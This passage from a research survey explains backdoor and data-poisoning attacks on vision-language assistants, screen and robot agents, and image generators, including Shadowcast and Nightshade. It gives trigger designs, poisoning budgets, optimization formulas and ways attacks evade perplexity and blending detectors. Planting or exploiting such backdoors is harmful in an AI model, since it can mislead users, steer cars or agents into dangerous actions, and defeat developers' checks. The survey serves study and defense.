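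*BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that makes smaller changes to the output by replacing one word with another, such as "red" with "green" in a description of a traffic light. The backdoor does not change outputs that lack the word "red". To teach the model this, the attacker also trains it on images that contain the trigger but require no replacement. An additional loss term keeps the image features close to those of the clean model.

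*BackdoorVLM* tested BadToken on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,000 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones. The attack produced refusals 99.9% of the time, but its word swap worked only 25.7% of the time and occurred 20.3% of the time even without the trigger. The benchmark used the original loss weights in a new setup, so tuning them might have improved the results.

### Which parts can carry a backdoor

Almost any large part of an assistant can hold a backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* trained different parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same noise patch, again with 1,000 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones (5%).

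| Parts trained | Targeted refusal | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 99.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Refusal worked whichever part of the model was trained. Perceptual hijack, which changes what the model appears to see, worked better through the encoder, while concept substitution, which changes a word, worked better through the language model. Small differences between these rates mean little, because another run in the benchmark, with what appears to be the same setup as the third row, had a perceptual hijack rate of 65.4% instead of 59.5%.

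LLaVA's projector seems to be too small to learn some backdoors. When Tao and colleagues trained only the projector on their 92 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 65.2% when they trained four middle layers of the language model. TrojVLM succeeded by training only the module between the encoder and the language model, but in BLIP-2 that module is a larger network with multiple layers.

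A backdoored encoder is a particular concern because many assistants can share it. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, present BadVision, which alters only the encoder and makes assistants built on it describe things that are not in the picture. Freezing the encoder during instruction tuning would preserve the backdoor. Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99%, but *BackdoorVLM* reports 52.7% for the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the Mona Lisa as the target.

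An attacker who distributes a model can plant a backdoor without changing its learned weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid the backdoor in the code that defines the model. The code checks the input for a trigger word and, if it finds one, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal features, so the attack needs no poisoned data.

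## Physical, semantic and context-dependent triggers

For most of the image backdoors described so far, researchers pasted a digital pattern into both the training and test images. That is a poor model of many real attacks. If a model gets its pictures from a camera on a car, an attacker usually cannot edit the pixels and has to put the trigger in the street, where distance, angle, lighting and cropping change how it looks. A fixed output is also a problem for the attacker, because a model that keeps giving the same strange answer soon looks broken. Researchers have therefore tried ordinary objects as triggers, triggers that depend on what the input means, and outputs that change with the picture.

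### When the test images look different

A patch can fail even if the attacker pastes it in perfectly. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested ten older attacks on the assistant OpenFlamingo. They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or a realist style, poisoned 5% of the examples (the main text gives no count) so that a trigger would produce the answer "banana", and tested the model on ordinary photos. The table shows the attack success rates for five image triggers on photos from COCO and Flickr30K.

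| Trigger | Trained on expressionist images | Trained on realist images |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 7.7% / 12.6% | 14.3% / 22.5% |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 99.2% / 98.7% | 98.4% / 96.9% |
| Change to the image's low frequencies | 51.5% / 59.2% | 1.0% / 0.1% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.8% / 0.2% | 0.9% / 0.5% |
| Pattern optimized on the victim model | 97.4% / 96.9% | 39.9% / 48.6% |

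Without the change of style, every image trigger worked more than 76% of the time, though at a higher poisoning rate of 10%. Liang and colleagues think the model fails to separate a simple patch from the style of the pictures around it.

The test puts the patch at a disadvantage because the researchers redrew every training image. When they left just a tenth of the data in its original style, the patch mostly kept working. They also built a set of 350,000 examples from mixed sources, which is closer to what a developer would use. Poisoning 0.2% of that set (700 examples) gave a success rate of up to 97%. The abstract gives this figure for the paper's own trigger, a yellow oval over the parts of the image that matter most for the correct answer, but the text reports it for the ordinary patch and the blended picture as well. So a change of style seems to be a serious obstacle only when nearly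 all the training data looks unlike the user's pictures. The main text reports caption quality for clean images, but not how often the model produced "banana" without a trigger.

### A red balloon as the trigger

An attacker who uses a physical object as the trigger doesn't need to edit the input. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye et al., 2024) describes BadVLMDriver, a backdoor for assistants that make high-level decisions for a self-driving car. When the trigger object is in view, the assistant recommends braking or accelerating suddenly. This is a training-level attack because the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the car's developer.

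Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model to add a balloon to 3,000 front-camera images from the nuScenes driving dataset, because photographing one in thousands of streets would be slow. A language model then rewrote the clean assistant's advice for each edited image to recommend the dangerous action. Each poisoned example had a clean counterpart that showed the same street without the balloon and kept the clean assistant's advice. Half of the 6,000 training examples were therefore poisoned, and the balloon was the main difference between them and the clean half.

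The researchers tested the models on 1,000 other nuScenes images, with and without the object edited in. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by how often the model recommended the same action when the object was absent.

| Model and action | Traffic cone | Balloon | Football | Rose | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, brake | 89.3% / 3.7% | 80.4% / 0.3% | 70.5% / 1.1% | 67.6% / 1.9% | 65.3% / 0.9% |
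| LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | 87.6% / 1.6% | 89.5% / 1.1% | 65.2% / 0.5% | 70.1% / 1.8% | 57.8% / 2.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, brake | 74.2% / 2.4% | 71.0% / 2.9% | 67.4% / 3.5% | 57.1% / 2.6% | 65.2% / 2.3% |
| MiniGPT-4, accelerate | 66.8% / 0.0% | 78.7% / 0.0% | 66.4% / 0.2% | 60.7% / 0.3% | 64.7% / 0.0% |

The same software added the objects for training and for testing, so a model could have learned to recognize traces of editing instead of the object. In a second test, on photos of real objects, LLaVA-1.5's success rates ranged from 65% to 92%, which makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The highest figure includes sudden acceleration toward people holding a red balloon, which the researchers tested on 100 photos. They used only 25 photos each for the cone and the football, so those rates are rough.

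False activations might expose this backdoor sooner than the percentages suggest. When the trigger was a balloon, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 1.1% of images without a balloon. (The paper's introduction gives 0.3%, which matches a different table.) At one decision per second, 1.1% would mean a false activation about every 90 seconds, although the errors would probably cluster in certain scenes. Ni and colleagues did not test the attack in a moving car, and counted it as successful when the assistant gave the wrong advice in text.

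The low rate of false activations depended on how the researchers built the data. When they used one fixed sentence for every poisoned response, the football's success rate for acceleration rose from 65.2% to 97.3%, but the model also recommended acceleration in 82.7% of images with no football. Without the clean twins, it recommended acceleration for every image. An attack success rate near 100% can therefore come from a model that misbehaves with or without the trigger. The backdoor was fairly easy to remove. Fine-tuning on 3,000 clean rear-camera images cut the football's success rate to almost zero.

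### A question that does not match the picture

The trigger can also be a relation between the image and the text. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSem, an attack whose trigger is a question that contradicts the picture. One test photo shows a cat in a green tie. The backdoored LLaVA answers "green" when asked what color tie the cat is wearing, but "bomb" when asked about the dog's tie. Neither the photo nor the question is unusual on its own, so a filter that examines them separately would not detect the attack.

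This attacker controls only the data. Zhong and colleagues took ordinary questions about pictures and swapped a color or an object in the question or the picture. They kept an altered example only if at least two of three other assistants classified the thing in the question as absent from the picture. They added 50 to 250 of these examples to 5,000 clean ones (1% to 5% of the clean number) and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on the mixture.

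With 250 poisoned examples, success rates were above 99% for altered questions and between 91% and 99% for altered pictures. A white square in the corner of the image worked less than 3% of the time at the same poisoning rate. But the measure of success is generous. For each test item, the researchers tried several mismatches, such as different wrong colors, and counted a success if any of them produced the target word. If each try works with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries works is

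$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Five tries that each work 60% of the time would score 99%.

With 100 poisoned examples, the object backdoors fired on at most 1.1% of questions that matched the picture. The color backdoors fired on up to 6.8%, with the highest rate in LLaVA after training on recolored pictures. In a test with 150 poisoned examples, adding ordinary questions about colors to the training data reduced LLaVA's rate from over 4% to less than 0.5%.

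However, none of these figures include people's mistakes. Someone who misjudges a color or calls a truck a car supplies the trigger by accident. The attacker then does not have to supply it, but ordinary users may discover the backdoor.

Backdoors trained on one type of mismatch, color or object, were rarely triggered by the other, with success rates from 1% to 21% even by the generous measure. The models had therefore not learned to detect contradictions in general. On a different dataset of images and questions, the backdoors still worked at least 78% of the time.

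For Qwen2-VL-7B, 50 altered object questions gave a success rate of 94.9% when mixed with 5,000 clean examples but only 47.2% with 1,000. With 150 altered questions and 3,000 clean examples, the rate was 35.9%. Adding clean examples should not make the attack stronger, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs.

### Clean-label poison for assistants

BadSem's training data still contains wrong answers, such as "bomb" for a question about a tie, which a reviewer would notice. CBV, the clean-label attack by Guo and colleagues, leaves all the text unchanged. Its main goal is to make an assistant say "dog" when a picture of a person contains the trigger.

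The attack uses a diffusion model to regenerate part of a correctly captioned picture so that it resembles an image with the trigger. At each denoising step, the model follows a direction s called the score, and CBV adds two terms to it:

$$s'=s+\lambda_I\nabla S_I+\lambda_T\nabla S_T.$$

$S_I$ is the CLIP similarity between the image being generated and the image with the trigger. $S_T$ is the generated image's similarity to the text paired with the triggered image, and the λs weight each term. The finished image still fits its caption, but training also associates the caption with features of the triggered image.

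At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2, InstructBLIP-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At 2%, it succeeded about 60% of the time on LLaVA. The paper does not report the number of poisoned samples. Five older clean-label methods, designed for image or video classifiers, succeeded at most 15% of the time in the same test. The attacker controls only the data and does not need access to the victim's model.

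Guo and colleagues do not report how often the poisoned models output "dog" without the trigger, or how often clean models output it with the trigger. Poisoning lowered LLaVA's CIDEr caption score on ordinary images from 131.2 to 121.1. CBV also leaves the camera problem unsolved, because its trigger is a faint pixel change that someone has to add digitally.

### Answers to a hidden question

A fixed output can reveal a backdoor even when nobody can see the trigger. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, adapted a filter that looks for out-of-place words in an assistant's answer. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. The score for word i in answer s is

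$$F_i=\mathrm{PPL}(s)-\mathrm{PPL}(s\text{ without word }i),$$

and the filter repeatedly removes words with high scores. A stock phrase inserted into a caption stands out. The filter cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

Tran and Nguyen's own attack, also called Phantasia, uses no stock phrase. When the image contains a faint noise pattern, the model ignores the user's question and answers one the attacker chose in advance, such as "What colors are most prominent in this image?" The answer depends on the picture and reads naturally, so the filter removed nothing. Another detector blends the input with other images and checks whether the answer stays the same. Phantasia can also evade this detector, because its answers change with the blend. The detector did catch the attack when the hidden question called for a different kind of answer than the user's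 question did, such as "a house" instead of a full caption.

This attacker controls training and uses 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples. One copy of the model, the teacher, learns to answer the hidden question when it appears in the prompt. A second copy, the student, gets the user's question instead and learns to imitate the teacher's answers, word probabilities and attention to parts of the image.

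On questions about images, Phantasia succeeded 55.2% and 73.1% of the time on two datasets with BLIP (an older open model). It succeeded 68.5% of the time with BLIP-2 and 43.1% with LLaVA. Without the trigger, the rates were between 1.3% and 3.5%. For BLIP's captions on Flickr8k, the success rate was 20.4% when the researchers compared the output's wording with a reference answer, but 100% when they checked only whether the model had done the attacker's task.

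Phantasia's elaborate training adds little over ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which reached 72.7% on the dataset where Phantasia reached 73.1%. An attacker who controls only the data could therefore probably plant a similar backdoor, at least if half the examples were poisoned. Neither detector makes the obvious check of whether the answer fits the question. A user who asks how many people are in a photo and gets "blue and white" has good reason to be suspicious.

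### Agents that operate screens and robots

Some assistants operate a computer or phone by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. A pasted patch is a more realistic trigger for these assistants, because an attacker can upload a product picture or profile photo that contains it, and the image reaches the model without passing through a camera.

*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the data that teaches a model to locate buttons and other elements on a screen. Each example consists of a screenshot, a description of an element, and the element's coordinates. In 6,551 of 65,487 examples (10%), the researchers put a 20-by-20-pixel patch of noise at a random place and changed the coordinates to those of the patch. The model then learned to click wherever the patch was, regardless of the instruction. The main version of the attack requires control over only the data.

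After poisoning, Qwen2-VL-2B chose the patch 94.1% of the time and Qwen2-VL-7B 94.8%, compared with 3.3% and 2.0% for the same models without poisoning. On screens with no patch, accuracy hardly changed, going from 71.0% to 71.6% for the smaller model and from 79.0% to 78.7% for the larger. This is the closest equivalent to a false-activation test, since without a patch the attack has no target for the click.

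The backdoor also survived when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean tasks to turn them into agents. The agents clicked the patch in 73% to 91% of phone tests and 91% to 98% of web tests. In one example, the patch was on an "Accept All" button for cookies, and the agent clicked it instead of searching for a laptop. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and the researchers warn that training all the weights might remove the backdoor.

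In a different setup, where GPT-4o planned the steps and the poisoned model only located them on the screen, the attack succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on web pages but about 40% on desktop screens. Ye and colleagues suspect that the desktop images' much higher resolution caused the drop, because shrinking a large screenshot to fit the model also alters the patch. Simpler attacks can impair a model more visibly. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025) found that two older text-based methods reliably backdoored a phone agent, OS-Atlas-Base-7B, but made it noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

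Robot models turn camera images and instructions into movements, so physical objects are an obvious choice of trigger. *BadVLA* (2025) used a stick as the trigger for the robot model OpenVLA and reports attack success rates of up to 98.3% in simulated tasks. The attack works by changing the training procedure. Data poisoning alone failed in the same experiments because it either ruined the robot's performance on every task or left it unresponsive to the trigger.

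The effects vary by attack. According to *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, BadVLA makes the robot move away from the objects it should handle, GoBA makes it pick up a "toxic box" instead, and DropVLA opens the gripper partway through a task. Some triggers do not require a foreign object. *FlowHijack* (2026) can use the state of an object that belongs in the scene, and *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the starting position of the robot's arm.

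Robot attacks have also moved beyond simulation and toward using less poisoned data. *AttackVLA* (2025) used a trigger combining an object and a phrase to make physical robots carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) aims for similarly sustained control at a poisoning rate of 1%. It first optimizes the texture, position and size of a 3D object on a frozen copy of the robot model, much as VL-Trojan optimized a patch for assistants.

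## Poisoning assistants with matching images and text

A backdoored assistant misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger, which most users' photos and questions don't. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger, so it can mislead anyone who asks an ordinary question about an ordinary photo. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made assistants identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden and call a hamburger with fries healthy. Their attacker controls only the training data, and every poisoned caption matches its image.

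### How Shadowcast builds a poisoned pair

The attacker chooses an original concept, which users will show to the assistant, and a destination concept, which the attacker wants it to describe instead. Suppose these are Trump and Biden. The attacker takes a real photo of Biden and has an existing assistant describe it. The description may not name him, so the attacker has a language model rewrite it to include his name. The result is a true caption, for example that President Biden is giving a speech in a suit and tie.

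Next, the attacker alters the photo so that the image encoder responds to it as if it showed Trump:

$$\min_{x_p}\;\|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

Here $x_d$ is the real photo of Biden, $x_o$ is a photo of Trump, and $x_p$ is the altered photo that goes into the training data. F is the image encoder, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean distance between two sets of features. $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any color value, and ε is the limit on that change. Xu and colleagues set ε to 8/255, so each red, green or blue value could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

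An algorithm starts from the real photo of Biden and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to bring its features closer to those of the Trump photo, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit. People still see Biden in the finished picture. Unlike an evasion attack, Shadowcast alters only training pictures.

### What the assistant learns from it

During fine-tuning, the assistant receives the altered photo $x_p$ and learns to produce its caption, $t_d$. The features that reach the language model are close to those of a Trump photo, and they stay close because the encoder is frozen. Any weight change that makes the Biden caption more likely for the altered photo therefore makes it more likely for the Trump photo as well:

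$$F(x_p)\approx F(x_o)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(t_d\mid F(x_p))\approx p(t_d\mid F(x_o)).$$

The pair looks correctly labeled to a human reviewer, but it affects the language model roughly as a Trump photo with a caption about Biden would.

One such pair might affect only photos very similar to $x_o$, so the attacker makes several dozen, each from a different pair of photos. The encoder already gives photos of the same person similar features, so the altered pictures spread across the region where Trump photos lie, and the model learns to associate the whole region with Biden. A new, unaltered photo of Trump also falls in that region, so the assistant names Biden. Real photos of Biden have different features and should still get the right name.

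Clean data can counteract this attack more directly than it can a backdoor, because a correctly captioned photo of Trump trains the model to do the opposite of what the attacker wants. The attack should therefore be easiest when the tuning data contains few pictures of the original concept.

### Four tasks and 3,500 clean pairs

Xu and colleagues tested two attacks meant to make the assistant mislabel a picture and two "persuasion attacks" meant to make it describe one misleadingly.

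| Original concept | Destination concept | Question in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Who is this person? |
| Check-engine light | Low-fuel light | What does this warning light mean? |
| Hamburger and fries | Healthy, nutritious food | Is the food in the image healthy? |
| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | Is this activity good for physical health? |

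They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,500 clean image-description pairs plus 5 to 200 poisoned ones. They made one pass through the data, freezing the encoder and using LoRA on the language model. For each task, they tested the fine-tuned model on 200 new photos of the original concept.

With 30 poisoned pairs (0.9%), the attack success rate was above 60% on both label tasks. With 50 (1.4%), it was above 95% for Trump and above 80% for the engine light. An answer counted as a success only if it named the destination concept and not the original. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on two standard sets of questions about images.

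Fifty examples in a single pass is very little training, about 28 weight updates in total at the batch size of 128. The assistant probably needs so little because it can already recognize both men and both warning lights, and only has to attach a familiar answer to a familiar kind of picture.

### Are the persuasive answers persuasive?

No single string marks a successful persuasion attack, so Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each answer agreed with the destination concept. LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described video games as good for physical health on about half of the test images, so the attack could at most double that baseline rate.

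Eleven people then rated answers from a clean model and from models with 50 and 100 poisoned pairs. They agreed with GPT-3.5's verdicts 99% of the time across 270 answers per task. The poisoned models' answers remained coherent and mostly relevant to the picture, though they were slightly less relevant for junk food.

The published examples suggest why relevance fell. A poisoned model shown a hamburger and fries answered that the food was healthy because it consisted of fresh vegetables such as tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, and another answer mentioned broccoli. The model was describing a different meal, which would be expected if the encoder's features for burgers had become linked to captions about salads. A user who can see the burger may well notice the mismatch. The video-game answers were harder to dismiss, since one was that games improve hand-eye coordination and reflexes, which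 at least concerns the activity in the picture.

However, the study did not measure persuasion. The raters knew that they were evaluating poisoned models and what the target concept was, and nobody asked them whether the answers had changed their minds. They also judged only the models' answers, not the training pairs, so the claim that people cannot detect the poison rests on the small limit on pixel changes and on example images, not on a test with reviewers.

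### Other encoders, cropping and compression

The attacker needs an image encoder to optimize the altered photos, but not the rest of the assistant. Xu and colleagues also tested encoders that differ from the target's by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on poison built with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2. The attack became weaker but generally still worked, and success rose with the number of poisoned pairs in every case except the junk food attack built with MiniGPT-v2. Different encoders seem to share enough weaknesses that some pixel changes made for one also work on another.

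Ordinary image processing did not reliably remove the poison either. The attack still worked on all four tasks when the training images were randomly resized and cropped, and it was stronger when the attacker had applied the same processing while making the poison. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, kept the attack from working well on one of the four tasks. Most of the attack's results improved when the attacker allowed for compression in advance. Xu and colleagues did not test any defense designed against poisoning.

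Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* that even imperceptible pixel changes leave an attack open to image-based defenses. Their own backdoors use concepts instead of pixel patterns.

### Why the same attack scored 0%

*BackdoorVLM* tested Shadowcast with cars as the original concept and bananas as the destination. With 200 poisoned images and about 20,000 clean examples (1%), the attack success rate was 0.0% on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

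The benchmark's explanation is that Shadowcast was designed for concepts from similar domains. All four original tasks pair similar concepts: two politicians, two dashboard lights, two kinds of food and two ways for children to play. A photo of a banana presumably has to change much more to resemble a car, and the limit of 8 color levels may not allow it. The language model also has more to unlearn, because cars and bananas have almost nothing in common.

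But the benchmark changed more than the concepts. It used nearly six times as much clean data, drawn from everyday photos in which cars are common, and ran the pixel optimization for 1,000 steps instead of 2,000. For concept substitution, it also kept correctly described examples of the original concept so that backdoors would activate only with their triggers. This is reasonable for a backdoor, but Shadowcast is supposed to affect every car, so these examples would have worked against it if its training data included them.

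The 0% result shows that Shadowcast doesn't work for every pair of concepts under ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show that the attack failed because the concepts were unrelated. Running the Trump-to-Biden task in the benchmark's setup would help determine the cause.

A later experiment at least confirms that the match between features is essential. In *TraceGuard*, a study of filtering, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reran Shadowcast on the original 3,500-pair dataset and got a success rate of 97.2%. They then weakened the alignment between the two concepts while keeping the share of poisoned pairs the same. The success rate fell to 55% when alignment was at 55% of its original strength, and to 10% when it was at 20%. A rate near zero would be unsurprising if the features of the altered banana photos moved only slightly toward those of cars.

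### MP-Nav: choosing what to confuse

Xu and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance and paired the photos at random. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *MP-Nav* that random choices waste poisoned examples and can make an attack fail, because the much larger number of clean examples dilutes their effect. Before any poisoning takes place, their method looks for pairs of concepts with similar meanings, then selects individual examples robust enough to keep their effect during training. The method is used with an existing attack, and Zhang and colleagues report that it significantly improved both Shadowcast and AtoB, an attack on image search.

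The first choice fits the Shadowcast results, where related concepts worked and an unrelated pair did not. An attacker who wants to cause one specific confusion can't swap it for an easier one, so they can use only the second half of the method. This limit may not offer much protection, since dangerous mistakes often involve similar things. *MP-Nav*'s summary for general readers gives the example of confusing one type of medicine with another.

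Choosing poisoned examples carefully may also make them easier to detect. Li and colleagues found that MP-Nav's poisoned images were unusually close to other images in feature space. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of clean examples, this density measure flagged 75% of MP-Nav's poison but only 3% of Shadowcast's.

### Larger datasets and newer assistants

The 50-pair figure calls for caution mainly because the tuning set was small. Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pairs but always used the same 3,500 clean ones, so it is unclear from their results whether an attacker needs a fixed 50 pairs or 1.4% of the data. For the 158,000 instruction examples that Liu and colleagues used for the first LLaVA, 1.4% would be about 2,200 pairs. A larger dataset is also likely to include more correct pictures of the original concept, especially if that concept is a famous person or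 a common object.

Shadowcast is therefore most clearly a threat to people who adapt a finished assistant with a few thousand downloaded examples, which is a common way to build a specialized model. They may not detect the poisoning by checking clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues removed every poisoned pair from their rerun, the attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 90.2% to 69.5%, so a developer who compared the two models on clean accuracy alone would have picked the poisoned one. The poisoned pairs have accurate captions, so the model probably learned something useful from them too.

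Training the encoder could also weaken the attack. The altered photo matches the Trump photo only for the encoder the attacker used, and if fine-tuning changes that encoder, it may no longer represent the two photos similarly. The main Shadowcast experiments and *BackdoorVLM*'s test both kept the encoder frozen. Developers of models such as Qwen3-VL train all parts together at an earlier stage, and poison added then would have to work while the encoder is changing.

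There is little evidence about assistants released since 2025. The 0% result on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is almost no evidence that the model resists poisoning, because the attack also failed on the older LLaVA-1.5 in the same test. *DPOison-VL* (2026) uses newer assistants (Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 with 1 and 8 billion) and reuses Shadowcast's photos of Biden and Trump. But it poisons a different stage, preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favor one over the other. Success there would not show that 50 captioned photos are enough to mislead the same models during instruction tuning.

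Results for clean-label attacks can also differ greatly between research groups. Li and colleagues came close to the original success rate when they reran Shadowcast. Guo and colleagues reported that their clean-label backdoor, CBV, was about as effective as existing dirty-label backdoors, but when Li and colleagues reran it, it succeeded only 4.4% of the time before any defense.

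## Poisoning a concept in text-to-image models

Shadowcast makes an assistant describe a picture wrongly. The equivalent attack on an image generator makes it produce the wrong picture for a word, such as a cat when a user asks for a dog. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) corrupted a single word in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with about 100 poisoned images, added to a fine-tuning set of 100,000 rather than to the original training data. Generators had seemed too large to poison because traditional attacks typically needed poison approaching 20% of the training set, or hundreds of millions of images for a model trained on billions.

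### Few training images per word

To poison one word, an attacker has to outweigh only the clean images related to it. Shan and colleagues counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of about 600 million image-caption pairs from LAION-5B. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 images, a pattern the researchers call concept sparsity. Even "dragon", a popular subject among users of image generators, appeared in only 0.049%.

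A picture of a parked car has almost no effect on what a generator learns about dragons, so it does little to dilute poison aimed at the word "dragon". In a test on a small generator, the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, averaging about 2% of that number. If that holds in general, the number of poisoned images relative to the concept's clean images predicts success better than the poison count alone or the poison's share of the whole dataset.

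### How Nightshade builds a poisoned pair

Suppose the attacker wants "dog" to produce cats, which are then called the anchor concept. The attacker takes captions of real dog pictures and draws from the 5,000 whose text embeddings are closest to that of "dog". A caption that is mostly about the dog concentrates the training on that word instead of spreading it over other things, as a caption about a family picnic with a dog would.

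The attacker then creates the anchor images by prompting an existing generator with "a photo of a cat" instead of collecting real photos. The generated cats are typical and resemble one another, so the poisoned examples push the model's weights in much the same direction. Real photos vary more, so their effects partly cancel out.

Finally, the attacker alters each real dog photo x by a small change δ:

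$$\min_{\delta}\;D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<p.$$

Here $x_a$ is an anchor image, F is the generator's image encoder, D is a distance between encoded images, and p limits how different the photo may look to a person.

This works because a latent diffusion model trains on the compressed grid that F produces, not on the pixels. If the altered dog photo has nearly the same grid as the cat, the network learns to recover a cat from the caption "dog". Training on this pair has roughly the same effect as training on a cat photo captioned "dog", but a person looking at the pair sees a correctly captioned photo of a dog.

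Shadowcast uses the same kind of pixel change, but its captions contain the answer the attacker wants. A text-to-image model outputs an image, so an attacker poisoning one hides the desired output in the training image and puts the targeted word in the caption.

### How many images it takes

Shan and colleagues tested four generators. They trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million image-text pairs and continued training Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd on 100,000 clean pairs each.

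For comparison, the Nightshade paper tested a plain dirty-label attack that paired unaltered cat pictures with dog captions. On SDXL, 500 such pairs (0.5%) had no obvious effect, but 1,000 (1%) had an obvious one. With Nightshade's optimized pairs, the attack success rate on SDXL was 85% with 100 poisoned images (0.1%) and 96% with 200 (0.2%). On the model trained from scratch, the success rate was more than 84% with 200 images (0.02%). Some of the images counted as failed attacks were also hardly usable, such as a dog with six legs.

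The figure of 100 images applies to a model update. If the 100,000 clean pairs mentioned dragons as often as LAION-Aesthetics does, they would contain about 49 dragon captions, and the 100 poisoned ones would outnumber them two to one. LAION-Aesthetics has roughly 294,000 dragon captions, and 2% of that is nearly 6,000, so poisoning a popular word during full-scale training would probably take thousands of images. That is still few for web data, since an attacker could once cheaply buy control of 41,000 images in LAION-400M.

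The attacker needs a generator's encoder to optimize the images, but it doesn't have to be the victim's. When Shan and colleagues made 200 poisoned images with one of the four models and trained a different one on them, the attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

### Related words and model implosion

Poisoning "dog" also corrupts the images generated for "puppy" and "husky", because the text encoder gives related words similar embeddings. On SDXL with 100 poisoned images, the success rate was 76% for the words closest to the target, 22% for a more distant group, and 5% for unrelated words. Users can't avoid the damage by choosing a synonym, but the spread also makes the attack easier to notice. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) describes this spread as a problem for attackers who want harmless prompts, such as one for a photo of a cat,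 to produce unsafe images, and also identifies similarity between concepts as an important cause.

Poisoning many concepts at once damages the whole model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL, the average CLIP similarity between prompts and images fell from 0.33 to 0.24; random noise scores about 0.20.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, traced this "model implosion" to cross-attention, the part of the network that connects words to regions of the picture. They mapped the regions each word influenced. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 pairs, 200 of them (1%) linking "bird" to chandeliers, the map for "bird" showed the outline of a chandelier. The model had learned a clear but false connection. When they poisoned hundreds of words with 40 images each, the maps for two unpoisoned words, "seashell"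 and "balloon", broke up into scattered dots.

They explain this by treating training as matching a map of text embeddings to a map of image embeddings, so that similar words go with similar images. A model can learn one exception, such as birds that look like chandeliers. With hundreds of exceptions, similar words are paired with unrelated images, and no simple rule connects the two maps. The network then produces something like an average of the conflicting targets, which corresponds to no recognizable object. Because all words share the same cross-attention weights, images generated from unpoisoned words also get worse.

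Ding and colleagues define a measure of how hard the matching is and prove that this measure rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that a hard matching problem leads to a ruined model, and their experiments support this for both fine-tuning and training from scratch. Clean-label poison had to cover more concepts than dirty-label poison to do the same damage. Ordinary defenses neither prevented the implosion nor repaired it efficiently, so the practical remedy is to restore a copy of the model saved before the attack.

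These experiments, however, used a large amount of poison. The 500 concepts, with 40 poisoned images each, made up 40% of the 50,000 pairs in the fine-tuning set. A developer who adds a broad new crawl to a model is unlikely to collect close to that share by accident.

### A deterrent for artists

Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade to artists as a last defense against companies that scrape their work despite opt-out requests and do-not-crawl notices. Companies can easily ignore such notices, but poisoned images would make doing so risky. Developers would have to pay for filtering or retraining, or license images instead. Nightshade can work without destroying any model, as long as it makes unlicensed images cost developers more than they are worth.

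Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports that by June 2025, people had downloaded Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze, which hinders the imitation of an artist's style, more than 8.8 million times. The downloads show that artists are interested, but not how many poisoned images are online or how many of those end up in training sets. No published measurement seems to show that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator.

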